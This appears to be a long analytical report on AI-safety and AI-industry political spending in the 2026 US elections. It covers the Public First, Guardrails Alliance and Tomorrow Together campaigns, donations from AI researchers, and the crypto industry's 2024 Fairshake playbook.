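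In Texas, a primary goes to a runoff if nobody wins more than half of the vote. De La Cruz, Mealer and Allred all fell short in March and went to runoffs in May. The network had spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Mealer before the first round, according to The Texas Tribune, and then increased its support for both. It also spent $98,000 against Mealer's rival Briscoe Cain. It spent a total of $400,000 on Allred.

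In North Carolina, Foushee, a sitting member of Congress, narrowly won her primary in March after Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million. Of the network's primary victories, this is the one where its money is most likely to have changed the result, because a small shift in votes would have been enough.

The Florida race was the most aggressive on the Republican side. Defending Our Values supported Singer and spent $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese, bringing its total there to almost $1.6 million. Singer won the nomination.

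Ten wins in 11 races is less impressive than it sounds, because incumbents rarely lose primaries and the network backed several. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who got about $263,000, had primary challengers but was already in office, as were Foushee and Maloy. The Texas runoffs are better evidence that the network was willing to take risks. But winning a close race does not show that the money caused the win, and the network lost the New York race, on which it spent more than on all the others combined.

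### The bet on both parties

Bores' share of the money obscures how much the network invested in Republicans. Outside New York, its Republican program, Defending Our Values, spent $7.9 million, more than two-thirds of the network's election spending there, while Jobs and Democracy spent $3.5 million.

Its founders think AI safeguards can appeal to both parties. In a press release quoted by Axios, Stewart said that protecting children and workers, and keeping advanced technology from China, "are not partisan issues." Carson wanted politicians of either party to know that they would not "stand alone" if they backed safeguards. Working with both parties is also practical, given the Senate's 60-vote rule. Nobody could be sure in the spring which party would run the next Congress, and a network with allies in both would have some access either way. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the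 University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the effect of AI money on policy would depend on which party won the House and which committees the new members joined.

Some Republicans already agreed with parts of the program. Ricketts wanted to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. De La Cruz supported chip export controls and better security at AI labs on her campaign website. Blackburn had opposed an attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws, according to Reuters. That put her at odds with many in her party on the issue that most divides the two networks.

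The strategy also looks weakest on preemption. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping write President Trump's AI framework into law. The framework calls on Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" on AI. Mealer's position on preemption was closer to Leading the Future's than to that of the network paying for her ads. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Party leaders would have pressed a new Republican member to vote for preemption, and the network had little evidence that its candidates would resist.

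The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because Carson does not oppose all preemption. He told CNBC that it would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington came up with a comprehensive federal approach. Others in the same movement were less willing to compromise. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal law that paired stronger safety rules with preemption of many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected it. Leicht counts Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he connects to Public First, among them. A Republican who took Carson at his word and offered such a deal might have received little support from safety groups.

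Public First Action also faces criticism from the left. The Substack newsletter One Thousand Means, in a comment under Transformer's article on the network's donors, accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also argued that the group's spending in contentious primaries was driving away potential allies on the left.

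Allred's race lends some support to the second charge. The network spent $400,000 to unseat his runoff opponent, Julie Johnson, a sitting Democratic member of Congress who had already called for a federal regulatory framework for AI. The network did have a reason to prefer Allred, who went further and proposed federal rules that would leave state laws in place.

The November results made the network's bet on Republicans look worse because, according to Gage, most of the Republicans it backed lost while the Democrats it backed won. But Democrats won the election by a wide margin, so the results are poor evidence about whether Republican voters or politicians will accept AI safeguards. De La Cruz, Mealer, Marques and Singer will not be in the House when it next votes on preemption, so the network will not find out how they would have voted.

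## The groups that opposed industry-backed candidates

Public First mostly spent its money helping politicians who favored AI safeguards. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly spent theirs attacking politicians they considered too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance in particular wanted to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money.

Help from a super PAC normally does a candidate very little harm. Leading the Future pays for the ads, and since most of them don't mention AI, few viewers find out what the sponsor wants. Suppose its ads gain a Democrat two points in a close race, but another group tells voters who paid for them and the candidate loses three points as a result. The candidate would have been better off without the help, and other politicians may notice and avoid the super PAC's support. The opposing group may not need to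 match Leading the Future's budget, as long as its message changes more votes per dollar.

Adam Green, who sits on the board of Guardrails' sister nonprofit, described the aim as turning the industry's volume of advertising "from an asset to a liability." His model was a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which, on this account, Elon Musk's $30 million drove people to the polls to vote against him. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026), a sympathetic report in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, cites a Pew poll to suggest that AI money could provoke the same reaction. Only 16 percent of people in the poll expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40 percent expected a negative one. But Musk was already one of the most famous people in the country, while few voters had heard of Leading the Future's donors,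 so Guardrails would have to tell voters who the donors were before it could turn anyone against them.

### Guardrails Alliance

The super PAC registered in May 2026 and launched on June 18. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the cycle, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it. Thomas, its executive director, previously co-founded and ran UltraViolet, a gender justice organization.

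Its first donors included two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The Working Families Party, the Movement Voter Project and UltraViolet Action also gave, as did individuals, including current and former tech workers.

Guardrails' donors were part of its message. Green told Wimbish that Anthropic had more money but lacked "clean hands" for this kind of attack. Voters can easily dismiss an ad that warns about AI companies buying elections if an AI company paid for it, but Guardrails could point to its donations from teachers and tech workers. The contrast with Anthropic's side is only partial, because Gage also lists AI industry employees among Guardrails' donors, though they gave their own money rather than a company's.

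Gage puts Guardrails and Tomorrow Together in a faction called "AI populists," separate from Public First. Public First's faction worries most that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while the populists worry most about who controls AI and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. On its *Who we are* page, Guardrails Alliance denies being against the technology and describes itself as a coalition of union members worried about jobs, parents worried about their children, AI safety researchers, and progressives with a long history of fighting corporate power.

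By mid-October, Guardrails had raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and 501(c)(4), about three-quarters of its goal. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the group disclosed $1.65 million in new donations on October 15. Its known ad spending was about $1.45 million, an eighth of what it had raised. It spent $250,000 on its first ads in June and $1.2 million in October against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

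Guardrails may have spent more on other races, staff and organizing, and it probably kept some money for the last weeks. If Axios' $48 million figure includes everything Guardrails had raised, up to $10 million of it may not have been spent on elections.

### How Guardrails used one race

The June ads ran in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Guardrails supported Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's AI safety law. Guardrails chose the race based on where its opponent, Leading the Future, was spending. A spokesperson told Wimbish that the group planned to shadow Leading the Future "to expose their money and agenda." By the time Guardrails launched, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary.

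Bores had also worked for the data company Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's donors. Thomas argued that the industry was treating Bores as a "defector" and wanted to discourage others in his position from following him. If Thomas was right, Leading the Future was using the race to warn politicians not to regulate AI, and Guardrails was using it to warn them not to accept Leading the Future's help.

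Guardrails then made two videos about the money. In one, it told voters that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat, and continued, "Let's send them a message." That line gives voters a reason to distrust the ads they have already seen, because it connects those ads to President Trump, but it doesn't explain what Bores' law requires or why AI might be dangerous.

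That was a sensible approach in a Manhattan Democratic primary, but it would work badly in a place like Montana, where a Republican might be glad to have a Trump donor's support. To make AI money a problem for Republicans as well, Guardrails would need a different argument, perhaps about jobs, children or the power of big companies.

The two videos cost $250,000, or about $1 for every $30 that Leading the Future had spent against Bores. They appeared five days before the June 23 primary, after early voting had begun. Bores lost, but it is hard to judge the method from that result because the ads came late and other groups had already spent many millions on both sides of the race.

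### The October ads and the letter

Guardrails began its general election campaign on October 7. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group would spend $1.2 million on digital, YouTube and streaming TV ads against three House candidates: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. Leading the Future had backed all three. Guardrails later also opposed Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican backed by Leading the Future, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

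On the same morning, Guardrails Action, the sister nonprofit, published a letter with its demands. The group warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The letter also made the threat easier to avoid, and a threat changes behavior only if its targets know how to avoid it. Candidates can choose whether to promise to regulate AI, but they cannot fully control whether they have Leading the Future's support, because a super PAC can buy ads for anyone.

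It came less than four weeks before the election, though, long after most candidates had chosen their allies and platforms. It was probably more useful to the next Congress and to anyone planning to run in 2028.

Donors may have felt the pressure before candidates did. A week before the October ads, news broke that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees protested. Curi credits Guardrails with an important part in rallying tech workers on AI, but OpenAI's employees had their own reasons to object to Brockman's political spending.

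### Tomorrow Together

Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in mid-October. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Unlike Guardrails, it opposed only Republicans, and it chose its House targets because of a vote they had cast.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on state AI regulation. Derrick Van Orden, Juan Ciscomani, Rob Bresnahan and Tom Barrett, who all represented swing districts in presidential battleground states, voted for it. Curi reported on October 29 that the group's $4 million campaign would attack the four for that vote (*In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, 2026).

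The charge was accurate but somewhat unfair. Nearly every House Republican voted for the huge tax and spending bill, so the vote shows little about what these four thought of AI. They differed from the rest of their party in holding competitive seats. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so it never became law.

Tomorrow Together also spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Husted and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). If that was on top of the $4 million for the House races, the whole campaign cost $6.5 million, several times what Guardrails is known to have spent on ads by mid-October. Both senators were among the 99 who voted to remove the ban, so the group needed a different argument against them.

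| Candidate | Race | Opposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Husted (R) | Ohio, Senate | both groups |
| Roger Marshall (R) | Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together |
| Derrick Van Orden (R) | Wisconsin, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Juan Ciscomani (R) | Arizona, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Rob Bresnahan (R) | Pennsylvania, House | Tomorrow Together |
| Tom Barrett (R) | Michigan, House | Tomorrow Together |
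| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, House | Guardrails Alliance |
| Jimmy Gomez (D) | California, House | Guardrails Alliance |

All ten candidates lost in November, when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage gives the two groups' combined record as 11 for 11, which counts Husted twice.

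Tomorrow Together based its House campaign on polls it commissioned from the firm Workbench Strategy. In all four districts, majorities said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. Voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by margins of seven to ten points. They were more concerned about attempts to block state AI rules than about disputes over data centers.

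That last finding is surprising, since a data center can affect a person's electricity bill while preemption is an abstract legal question. It deserves some caution because the group that paid for the polls was about to run ads on the subject and shared the results with a reporter to promote them. People also often tell pollsters that an issue matters even if it would not change their vote. The polls still explain why the group thought a procedural dispute about state law could work in a 30-second ad.

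The campaign also worked against Public First's effort to build support in both parties. A Republican worried about losing a swing seat might respond to the ads by voting against the next ban on state AI laws. Another might conclude that Democrats will attack Republicans over AI whatever they do, and stop looking for a compromise. Tomorrow Together made the second reaction easier to justify by attacking Republicans for a vote their party leaders had demanded and attacking no Democrats.

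### Pledges to refuse the money

Advocacy groups had been trying to isolate Leading the Future for months without buying election ads. On April 15, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. Their letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), named five of the Democrats: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The groups objected to the network's Trump-supporting donors and to its support for preemption, which they called a threat to state laws that protect children and workers.

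The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, launched a larger campaign called *Bleeding the Future*. They ask politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future, and their tracker lets voters look up their own representatives. More than 50 organizations joined, including the climate group Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible, and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. Early signers included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, all Democrats.

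A candidate who takes the pledge cannot stop Leading the Future from buying ads but can turn down an endorsement and say publicly that the help is unwelcome. Leading the Future has less reason to spend on someone who will denounce its ads, and opponents can easily criticize a signer who later keeps quiet about them.

Politicians whom the network was unlikely to support anyway gave up little by signing. Markey already had two AI bills, one on civil rights and one on young people's privacy. The harder test was whether a Democrat with the network's endorsement would give it up.

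The campaign's slogans also simplified who was behind the money. *Bleeding the Future* tells visitors that ChatGPT and Palantir built the super PAC. The connection is fair to raise because OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder are prominent donors, but their companies did not pay for the network.

Leading the Future disputed that its support showed hostility to regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported in May that all three had said AI needed regulating, for reasons that included privacy, jobs and the environment. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the network, said it wanted a broad coalition that would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework." If that was sincere, counting the network's support against candidates would penalize some Democrats who wanted AI rules.

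Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress rejected that defense in an interview reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He said that candidates lose credibility when they call for regulation but take money from people who want none. That overstates Leading the Future's opposition to regulation, since its public position favors light national rules. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because a politician can favor "regulation" in a speech and then vote for a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Leading the Future cares most about that vote.

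### The dispute over Jimmy Gomez

Gomez was the only Democrat Guardrails targeted in the general election, and the decision to target him divided people who otherwise agreed about AI. His opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist and former neighborhood council president. California puts the top two primary candidates on the November ballot regardless of party, so a Democratic incumbent can face a challenger from the left.

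Gonzales-Torres had made outside money her main issue long before Guardrails got involved. The Intercept (2025) reported that she entered the race in April 2025, accusing Gomez of selling out the district to special interests. Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers, promised to help her raise small donations. Common Dreams reported her claim that Gomez had accepted $2.3 million from the pro-Israel group AIPAC and $500,000 from crypto lobbies, then voted for Trump's crypto agenda.

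Leading the Future's endorsement fit easily into that argument. Gonzales-Torres signed the QuitGPT pledge and linked the network to local pollution. Her district was recovering from a warehouse fire, and she argued that Leading the Future's campaign for data centers would bring similar disasters to other communities. The comparison is loose, since the warehouse was not a data center, but it gave voters a local reason to care about a national super PAC. The New York ad had made no such local appeal.

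Gomez's defenders, including BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, pointed to his wider record. Some Democrats also warned that attacks on Democrats could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

That could not happen in Gomez's district, where a Democrat was going to win either way. Guardrails' other general election ads did not carry the risk either, because they all opposed Republicans. The warning is more serious for future races in swing seats, where a Democrat who gives up Leading the Future's help could lose narrowly to a Republican who keeps it. The industry could also stop courting Democrats and give mainly to Republicans. Hashim, writing in Hashim and Irwin's newsletter before the election, expected Leading the Future to regroup around a "much more partisan" plan for 2028.

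After the election, Guardrails described its goal as making AI money "politically toxic," according to Gage. The money can't become toxic if Democrats can take it without consequences, and attacking only Republicans would let Leading the Future keep its allies in both parties. On this reasoning, a safe Democratic seat was the best target because Guardrails could punish an incumbent without handing the seat to a Republican.

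Gomez also had plenty of warning, because the coalition letter had asked him by name to disavow the endorsement almost six months before the ads. Leading the Future's support still counted against him in October. Guardrails could fairly argue that it had not surprised an ally with an attack over a donation he didn't know about.

The lesson of Gomez's defeat for other Democrats is less clear. He faced attacks over AIPAC, crypto and AI money at once, from a challenger who had been campaigning against him for a year and a half. An incumbent without those other problems might reasonably still want Leading the Future's help. CHC BOLD PAC adjusted quickly, and its account of a post-election press conference lists Gonzales-Torres among the new members of Congress who attended.

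## Gifts from AI researchers and other individual donors

The $48 million that Axios counted includes money from individual donors, some of which trackers of super PAC spending can miss. For example, when an engineer gives $3,500 to a House campaign, the gift appears only in the campaign's filing.

### The donors Axios named

Curi names two researchers whose gifts are part of the total: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The article also describes a third donor, Jacob Eliosoff, but gives no amounts for any of the three.

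Cerón Uribe's largest known gift went to a super PAC, so no cap applied. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC in June, lists $200,000 from Cerón Uribe on April 23. Dream NYC worked to elect Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat. So an OpenAI employee and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were funding opposite sides of one primary months before the staff protest over Brockman's donations. Gage lists $25 million from Brockman and his wife, 125 times what Cerón Uribe gave.

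Trackers already record the $200,000 when Dream NYC spends it on ads, so it is one of the gifts the Axios figure may count twice.

Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, Calibrated Markets, and is active in New York's effective altruism community, whose members try to put their money and effort where they will do the most good. He told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and its work for candidates. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, crypto money had too much influence on most candidates' positions on regulation. He worried that politicians would "feel like they can't say anything" if a rich and ruthless group might go after them. Eliosoff has given to both Democrats and Republicans, choosing people who seem open to taking AI risks seriously and well placed to pass regulation.

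Other donors similarly told Curi that they cared less about party or particular policies than about industry money silencing candidates on an unpopular technology. The blog Astral Codex Ten had made a similar argument in December 2025, writing that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's political spending "basically worked" in 2024 and would probably work again.

This explanation fits the one Michael Cohen, Public First's donor at Berkeley, gave Transformer, although donors who talk to reporters have an obvious reason to describe their giving as a defense of open debate. If these donors are typical, Leading the Future's launch announcement helped its opponents raise money.

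### How capped gifts add up

If 100 people each give the same candidate the legal maximum of $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, the campaign receives $700,000. No law limits how many candidates a person can support, so the same 100 people could give $35,000 each to put $3.5 million into five campaigns. In a district where the primary decides the race, only half of the money helps, because a campaign can't spend general-election gifts on the primary.

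On June 4, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 gifts from Anthropic staff to Bores, totaling $186,000. That is close to the $196,000 they would have given if every gift had been $3,500, the maximum for one election.

Across all candidates, Transformer found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Anthropic donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500, while the top three together gave more than $285,000, almost a third of the money. The largest donor gave $146,000, which would require donating to at least 21 campaigns at $7,000 per candidate. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment research until May, gave more than $24,000.

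The candidates who received the most from Anthropic's staff were Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's frontier AI law and won a seat in Congress in November. Together they received about a third of the total.

Anthropic also created its own PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. It collects voluntary gifts from employees and can pass them on to candidates. It had raised $119,019 by late May but had not yet chosen anyone to support. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees donate as private citizens.

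Campaigns value these gifts more than the same amount of super PAC advertising. A candidate can spend a direct gift on staff, rallies or whatever message the campaign thinks will work, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for campaigns and super PACs and now runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates want direct gifts to fully fund their campaigns before they want super PAC support. Candidates also have no control over an outside group's ads, and a bad ad can hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

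AI super PACs had spent about $25 million by the time Transformer published its analysis, roughly 20 times what the two companies' employees had given to campaigns by the end of March.

Trackers can miss individual donors. Transformer finds AI companies' employees by matching the employer named in each filing, so it would miss a fund manager like Eliosoff or someone who had retired. Filings also contain mistakes. One donor's $17,500 in gifts appeared under OpenAI although the person had left for Anthropic in 2024. Gifts too small for campaigns to itemize are also missing.

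FEC data also leave out gifts to state candidates. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) searched state databases and found that Brown had given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brown had also given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz connects these donations to Anthropic's efforts to improve its relations with the Trump administration. An employee's gift can therefore have little to do with AI safety, so counting every gift from Anthropic's staff would overstate the safety side's money, even though the trackers miss other donors.

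### How donors found candidates

Transformer attributes the scale of the giving partly to effective altruism, which has many followers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and partly to high pay at AI companies. Employees there often earn high six-figure sums and occasionally millions, and many have pledged to give much of it away. Transformer also found that the named donors to Public First's PACs came from effective altruist and AI safety circles.

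Many of these people read LessWrong, an online forum where users have discussed the risks of advanced AI for years. Several public threads there asked readers to support particular candidates. One appeal for Bores, posted on October 20, 2025, the day he announced his campaign, urged readers to donate that day, saying donations would probably be worth the most then. It included a link that would tell the campaign the donor cared about AI safety. Two days later, after Wiener announced his campaign, another appeal suggested him as the next choice for people who had already given Bores the maximum.

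The first appeal also gave a best guess that an extra $85,000 on the first day would raise Bores' chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, a $3,500 gift would add about 0.04 points. Donors can use such an estimate to compare a campaign with other uses of the money, such as a research grant, which is how effective altruists usually decide where to give. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, as Fortune (2026) reported, but one election can't show whether the estimate was right. The estimate was also made before super PACs on both sides had spent many millions on the race. That spending probably made a few thousand dollars of extra advertising matter less.

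The shared donation link may have mattered as much as the money. If 50 people each give $3,500 through the same link, the candidate knows which issue brought in the $175,000 and has a reason to keep those donors happy. Without the link or some other explanation, the campaign would have little idea why they gave. This is legal as long as the donors give their own money, and it is more open than a gift through a 501(c)(4). But it gives an organized group of well-paid people a kind of influence that 50 unconnected donors would not have.

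That openness is risky for donors. The appeal for Bores warned that donations are public and could affect a reader's career, and the one for Wiener advised people in policy jobs to be careful about giving against an incumbent. One reader replied that effective altruists worry far too much about this. The worry seems more reasonable now that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom," as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

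### You Can Push Back and Dream NYC

Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, gave $3.5 million to the super PAC You Can Push Back in April. Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen* lists two earlier gifts of $3,500 each to a California House candidate on March 18, which together reached the legal limit.

Larsen gave all but $1,500 of the money You Can Push Back had raised by the end of May, according to the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Dream NYC had a few more donors. The first was Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, who initially gave $50,000. Ziegler had given a total of $290,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer, and gave another $500,000 on May 5. Jane Street employees gave $150,000 in all, and Cerón Uribe gave $200,000. Together, these donors gave about 95 percent of what Dream NYC had raised by early June.

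| | You Can Push Back, to May 31 | Dream NYC, to June 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $3.52 million | $1.20 million |
| Largest donor | Chris Larsen, $3.51 million | Daniel Ziegler, $790,000 |
| Independent expenditures | $1.90 million | $0.92 million |
| Other spending | $1.04 million | $0.18 million |
| Cash on hand | $0.58 million | $0.10 million |

The "other spending" row shows how a tracker that counts only independent expenditures can understate even a super PAC's spending. You Can Push Back had paid out $2.9 million, but such a tracker would have shown $1.9 million. The rest included $350,000 for consulting on a field program and $250,000 for campaign consulting. Trackers can also be out of date. On June 4, Transformer's page for Dream NYC showed $581,549 in independent expenditures, less than two-thirds of the amount in the PAC's own report for the period ending June 3.

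Dream NYC's advertising was all for Bores. You Can Push Back later spent $977,000 to help the Democrat Manny Rutinel in the primary for Colorado's 8th district, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Rutinel won the seat in November. You Can Push Back had also spent $3.3 million for Bores by early July. The two sums come to almost $4.3 million, so the PAC must have raised at least $750,000 more after May, presumably from Larsen.

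Larsen is harder to classify than the researchers. Wimbish describes Larsen as an investor in Anthropic, which gives Larsen a financial interest in a company that Congress may regulate. AI is also only part of Larsen's political giving. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Larsen has spent millions on local and state races in California this year.

The larger groups' published figures fall $12 million short of the Axios total. Dream NYC's ads, the Colorado spending and the gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees account for about $3 million of that gap, though a few of those gifts probably had nothing to do with AI. The remaining $9 million or so would have to come from later gifts, donors at other employers and more super PAC spending.

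### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Curi's article also mentions Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic, that has funded AI safety groups for years. Curi presents the researchers' donations as adding to those groups' advocacy and giving, but does not report that Coefficient Giving provided any of the $48 million.

Grants and campaign money need separate totals. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant equals three-quarters of the Axios figure, but it pays for research at a charity, and US law bars charities from supporting candidates. Critics can reasonably count grants to advocacy groups as political influence, since those groups may lobby or try to change public opinion. But such grants are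 campaign money only if a group that may legally do so spends them on elections. The filings of Dream NYC and You Can Push Back list no gifts from Coefficient Giving.

Employees of Coefficient Giving and Redwood gave to Bores and Wiener, according to Transformer. Those gifts should be counted as campaign money from the employees themselves. A grant may have helped pay a Redwood researcher's salary, but the researcher decides how to spend it. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor, but Transformer's totals for employees' gifts come from FEC filings, which anyone can check.

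Much larger sums may follow. Stan estimates the next wave of AI safety funding at $40 billion a year and writes that it depends on two stock market listings. The caps would keep nearly all such money out of candidates' own accounts, and the tax rules also favor nonprofits. An employee who sells shares to donate to a campaign owes capital gains tax on the sale, but giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) avoids that tax, as Transformer notes in a correction to its article.

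## The crypto industry's 2024 model and its copy for AI

Jacob Eliosoff and other donors on the safety side said they gave because they feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money seemed to scare politicians away from regulating the industry. Most of the crypto money went through Fairshake, a network of three super PACs. Its main donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. The lead committee passes money to Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Duong (2026), of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, puts the network's 2024 spending at $131 million across 71 congressional races.

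### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake raised a large sum early and publicized it. By the end of January 2024, nine months before the election, it had more than $85 million to spend, which was more than the National Rifle Association and the gun control group Everytown had raised combined, according to Fortune (2024). A few people and companies supplied nearly all of it. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* lists $11 million from each of Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and $5 million from the Winklevoss twins, who founded the exchange Gemini. Of the eight companies that gave, four had settled charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or were facing them, so they had an interest in who wrote the rules.

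A fund that size can change what candidates say before the group buys any ads. Fairshake stayed out of Nevada's Senate race, yet both candidates added pro-crypto language to their websites, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024). A person familiar with the group told Bloomberg that its backers considered this a success, whether the candidates were hoping for money or trying not to become a target. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen described the message to lawmakers as "Support us and we'll stay out of your race."

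The threat needed a few examples to be believable. The first was Katie Porter, a progressive member of Congress running for an open Senate seat in California. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 against her before the March primary, according to Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*. Fairshake claimed in its ads that she had taken money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies while saying otherwise, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Her campaign replied that billionaires were trying to rig the election with misinformation. Google took down one of the ads for breaking its advertising rules. Porter did not make it to the general election.

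Sources disagree on whether she had opposed the crypto industry. Bloomberg reported that she had voted against pro-crypto bills, but *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) says that she had taken no real position on the industry and that the attack caught her off guard. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that the group entered many races that made little sense, largely "to get the headline," because it expected to win them. A Fairshake spokesperson rejected this account and said the group chose races only by whether a candidate would help pass its legislation.

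Two House primaries later that year fit the insider's version fairly well. Fairshake spent $2.08 million against Jamaal Bowman in New York and $1.41 million against Cori Bush in Missouri, and took partial credit for their defeats. But a super PAC tied to the pro-Israel group AIPAC had started attacking Bowman a month before Fairshake did and Bush two months before, and it spent about four times as much as Fairshake on the two races.

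The Ohio Senate race was closely contested. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which crypto bills have to go through, and was one of the industry's most vocal critics. Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, according to Follow the Crypto. It spent nearly all of that between mid-August and mid-September, according to Sludge (2024). The ads praised Moreno's family and his views on energy, and The Washington Times (2024) found that none of them mentioned crypto. Brown was six points ahead before the ads began, but he lost the election.

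Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio is the best evidence for Fairshake's power in 2024, though it is hard to say how much of the swing against him came from the ads. Donald Trump carried the state on the same day, and a Democrat there would have struggled even without $40 million of crypto money against him.

The ads avoided crypto because few voters cared about it. Coinbase had described 50 million Americans as a potential voting bloc, but a Fortune columnist (2024) doubted that a "crypto voter" existed. The columnist suspected that the industry privately agreed, since its super PACs never mentioned crypto in the races that mattered most.

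### Backing likely winners

Fairshake also spent about $20 million supporting two Democrats who won close Senate races, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Including Ohio and California, it spent about $70 million on four Senate contests. It spread the other $61 million over 67 races, an average of roughly $900,000 each, and many of those were never in doubt.

According to Molly White, the crypto industry deliberately followed a "back the winners" strategy in 2024. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group founded by Coinbase, gives politicians grades that help crypto firms decide whom to support. White found that 82 percent of the candidates it endorsed that year had at least a 75 percent chance of winning, and 32 were already in office. Fairshake largely kept out of the Massachusetts Senate race, where John Deaton ran on an openly pro-crypto platform against Elizabeth Warren,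 probably crypto's best-known critic in Congress. Deaton lost by nearly 20 points. White writes in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026) that Fairshake likely held back because a defeat would have hurt its reputation for winning.

Donors can benefit from spending on a safe candidate, who will be in Congress next year and may remember who helped. The victory also adds to the donor's total wins. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted 53 winners among the 58 candidates on whom crypto super PACs had spent in 2024, or 91 percent. Fairshake claimed the same rate and cited it as proof that "the voters last year were clear." Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, concluded that, for politicians, "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

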